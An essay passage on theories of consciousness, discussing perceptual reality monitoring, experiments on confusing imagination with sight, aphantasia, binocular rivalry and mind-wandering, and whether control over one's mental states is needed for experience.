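Imagination also changes experience from within, by producing an image of something that isn't there. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, give the example of imagining whether a couch will fit through a door. A separate system for imagining would need its own copy of everything the brain has learned about how objects look as they turn. Copying only the image of the couch wouldn't be enough, because a single image doesn't show how the couch would look when turned. It is therefore more efficient to imagine with the perceptual system, but the brain then needs some way to tell whether it is seeing a couch in the doorway or imagining one.

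Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory of consciousness is based on this problem. Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* how it is supposed to work. Suppose you are looking at a red dot. Cells in your visual system represent the dot, but the same cells sometimes fire because of random noise, or because you remember or expect a dot. A mechanism that Michel calls the *discriminator* estimates whether the activity comes from the world, mainly by how far it rises above the usual noise. It then sends a *pointer* to the system that forms beliefs. Like the address of a file, the pointer lets other systems find the redness without containing it. It comes with a label, such as "reflects the world right now" or "internally generated".

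If the label marks the signal as reflecting the world, you get a strong urge to believe that there is a red dot, even if someone tells you there isn't. Michel thinks this is why nobody can reason a headache away. If the discriminator sends no pointer, you don't experience the dot, although your visual system still represents it. Experience therefore depends on the discriminator passing a signal on. The signal doesn't have to be judged real, because imagining a red dot is an experience too.

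In this theory, control is a clue to where an experience comes from. If an image changes whenever you want it to, you are probably producing it yourself. Michel adds that this isn't conclusive, because you can also change what you see by moving your eyes. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that some images come to mind involuntarily, and that people deliberately attend to real things as well as imagined ones. None of this suggests that a person has to control an image to experience it.

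The theory doesn't require imagination either. A creature that couldn't imagine anything would still have noisy nerve cells, so it would still need a discriminator. A creature with perfectly reliable senses and no imagination, memory or expectations wouldn't need one, and the theory implies that without one it would experience nothing. It would be strange if better senses took away a creature's experience. Lau could reply that no real nervous system is free of noise, but this doesn't explain why noise should affect whether seeing feels like anything.

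The theory offers a neat explanation of blindsight. Suppose that in a healthy brain noise produces about 10 units of activity and a spot of light produces 20, so the discriminator accepts anything above 15. After an injury, noise produces only 4 units and the spot produces 12. The spot still stands out from the noise, so the patient can guess well. But if the discriminator hasn't adjusted to the lower noise, it will reject the spot because 12 is less than 15. DB often reported some awareness when every patch in a block of trials was in his blind field, and none when a block mixed the two fields, perhaps because he adjusted to the weaker signals within the unmixed block. This is speculation, but it predicts that a patient who learned the new noise level should begin to see, which could be tested.

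Michel also applies the theory to images fixed on the retina. Objects in the world don't usually follow your eyes, so the discriminator discards such images and they fade. Yet a fixed image returns if an experimenter makes it flicker, even though it still follows the eye. Michel could say that flickering is a sign of an outside cause, but almost any property of a signal might serve as a cue, which makes the theory hard to refute.

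Michel imagines a robot with colour sensors, a discriminator and a general ability to form beliefs. It might report that it knew there was nothing red in front of it but still had an urge to believe there was. Michel thinks this is as good a guess as any about what a conscious machine would be like. The six-sensor thermostat has a crude discriminator, since it scores each sensor and lets one of them affect the heater. The only clear difference between the thermostat and Michel's robot is that the robot can form beliefs. Dretske also needed beliefs to explain why we don't feel our blood pressure.

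### Mistaking imagination for sight

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran an online version with about 270 people, who imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while watching flickering noise and rated how vivid the image was. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes slowly appeared until they were barely visible, either at the angle the person was imagining or at right angles to it. Each person then said whether the stripes on that trial had been real or imagined. Each person did this only once, because people who know that something might appear start looking for it.

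Dijkstra and Fleming compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Are matching stripes more likely to seem real? | How vivid is the imagery of people who say "real"? |
|---|---|---|
| The brain keeps imagery and sight apart | No difference | No difference |
| The brain discounts what it intends to imagine | Less likely | Less vivid |
| The brain adds the two signals together | More likely | More vivid |
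| *What happened* | *More likely: 41%, against 25%* | *More vivid: 3.12, against 2.16* |

The vividness ratings in the last row come from people who saw matching stripes. The results fit the third hypothesis, that people judge something to be real when the combined signal is strong enough. But people might have confused the two questions and rated the real stripes instead of their own image, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people and no real stripes. Those who wrongly thought they had seen something real rated their imagery 2.8 for vividness on average, compared with 2.29 for the others.

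This result is surprising if you expect the mind to keep track of what it does. In the tickling experiments, people's brains seemed to discount touches they had caused themselves. Here people imagined stripes on purpose, but their intention didn't lead them to discount the image. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the brain has less need to discount imagery because it is usually much weaker than sight, while a touch from your own hand can be as strong as one from someone else's.

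In 2025 Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues published a brain-scanning study of the same problem in *Neuron*. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) summarizes it as showing that these judgements depend on signals in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which higher regions monitor. A discriminator needs roughly this arrangement. But Dijkstra, Morales and Peters note that higher-order theorists disagree about what the higher regions respond to. Lau's theory requires a special signal for reality, while Fleming's treats vividness as the main clue.

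All these studies are about how people judge where an experience came from. The people who said "imagined" were having an experience just as much as those who said "real". Even the feeling of reality can differ from the judgement, since lucid dreams feel real to people who know they are dreaming (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024, *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*). To support Lau's account of experience itself, researchers would need to show that experience disappears when the discriminator fails to respond to a strong sensory signal.

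### People who can't picture anything

Some people have no voluntary visual imagery, a condition Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. If you ask them to picture an apple, they can describe one, but nothing appears in the mind's eye. They might have ordinary images and just describe them differently, so researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on description. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found that most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright. The pupils of people with aphantasia responded normally to bright shapes on a screen but not to imagined ones.

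The ability to form visual images at will isn't necessary for visual experience. People with aphantasia lack this ability, but they still see, and nobody doubts that they experience what they see. Some lose their imagery as adults and can compare their lives before and after. One man, known as MX, lost his in his sixties after a heart procedure, and his sight remained normal. Mass General Brigham's *Exploring the Neural Basis of Visual Imagination* reports that the brain injuries that cause aphantasia all connect to one region, which is active when people picture things.

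Aphantasia doesn't refute the wider requirement, because people who have it can still direct their attention. Dijkstra and Fleming cite a study in which people with aphantasia did as well as other people at attending to a particular visual feature. Many can also imagine sounds, and many have visual dreams.

Aphantasia may also involve control without experience. Fleming and Dijkstra suggest in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that the exact form of the brain's activity during imagery may affect whether the imagery reaches awareness. If so, someone with aphantasia might change the activity of their visual system by trying to picture an apple, yet experience no image of one. The ability to alter one's internal states on request, which some language models have, would then be poor evidence that the altered states are experiences.

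### Experiences that resist control

Binocular rivalry shows that people may have little control over what they see. If one eye looks at red vertical stripes and the other at green horizontal ones, you usually see one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a mixture. The patterns keep alternating although nothing on the screen changes. In 2004 Ming Meng and Frank Tong asked people to keep seeing one of two images for as long as they could. Participants had a good deal of control over which way an ambiguous drawing of a cube seemed to face, but much less over which image they saw in rivalry.

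Imagination has some effect on rivalry. In 2008 Joel Pearson, Colin Clifford and Tong found that if people imagined one of the patterns first, they were more likely to see it when the rivalry began. Rebecca Keogh and Pearson reported in 2018 that people with aphantasia didn't show this effect. They still saw the patterns alternate, so they had the experience without being able to influence it in this way.

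An afterimage is harder to change. If you stare at a red square and then look at a white wall, you see a bluish-green square that follows your eyes. You can make it look bigger by looking at a more distant wall, and you can attend to something else, but you can't turn it yellow by deciding to. Pain is similar. A demanding task can reduce it and worrying about it can increase it, but someone with a bad burn can't stop the pain by wanting it to stop.

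An experience can be conscious even if the person having it can't change it at will, since someone who fails to change a severe pain still feels it. A defender of the requirement can say instead that a conscious being must be able to change some of its perceptions, or change each of them slightly. The second suggestion allows for pain and binocular rivalry, but it makes control a matter of degree, and the degree of control has little to do with how vivid an experience is. People can change a faint mental image of a burn far more than the pain of a real burn, even though the real burn hurts more.

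### How seldom people steer their own thoughts

People use what mental control they have less than they suppose. In a 2010 study, Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask more than 2,000 adults at random moments what they were thinking about. About 47% of the time, they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. In a 2013 paper on mind-wandering, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used findings like this to argue that people lack mental autonomy, or control over their own thinking, for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives, counting dreams as well as daydreams.

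Metzinger's point is that people often can't control their thoughts, not just that they don't bother to. Control includes being able to stop, and while you are lost in a daydream you usually can't stop it, because you haven't noticed that you are daydreaming. You eventually notice, but not because you decided to. Until then, the daydream may be vivid, and you may find it enjoyable or painful.

The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate that depends on what counts as control. Someone daydreaming on a train might look up at once if the guard asked for a ticket, and a defender could say this person was able to redirect their attention throughout. But the guard's voice caused the change. If being redirectable by something outside is enough, then the first version of the six-sensor thermostat, which turns to whatever changes most, has the same ability.

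A better test case would be someone who couldn't direct their thoughts for weeks and could later describe the experience. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had a stroke affecting the inner surface of her left frontal lobe. She lay in bed with her eyes open and hardly spoke or moved, though she could follow people with her eyes. About a month later, after she had largely recovered, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't talked because her mind had been "empty" and she had "nothing to say".

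If she remembered correctly, she kept hearing and understanding people while directing almost none of her mental life. She may still have been *able* to shift her attention or picture something, but never wanted to. It is hard to say what would distinguish being unable from not wanting to in a person who wants nothing, and we can't tell from her report, since she never tried.
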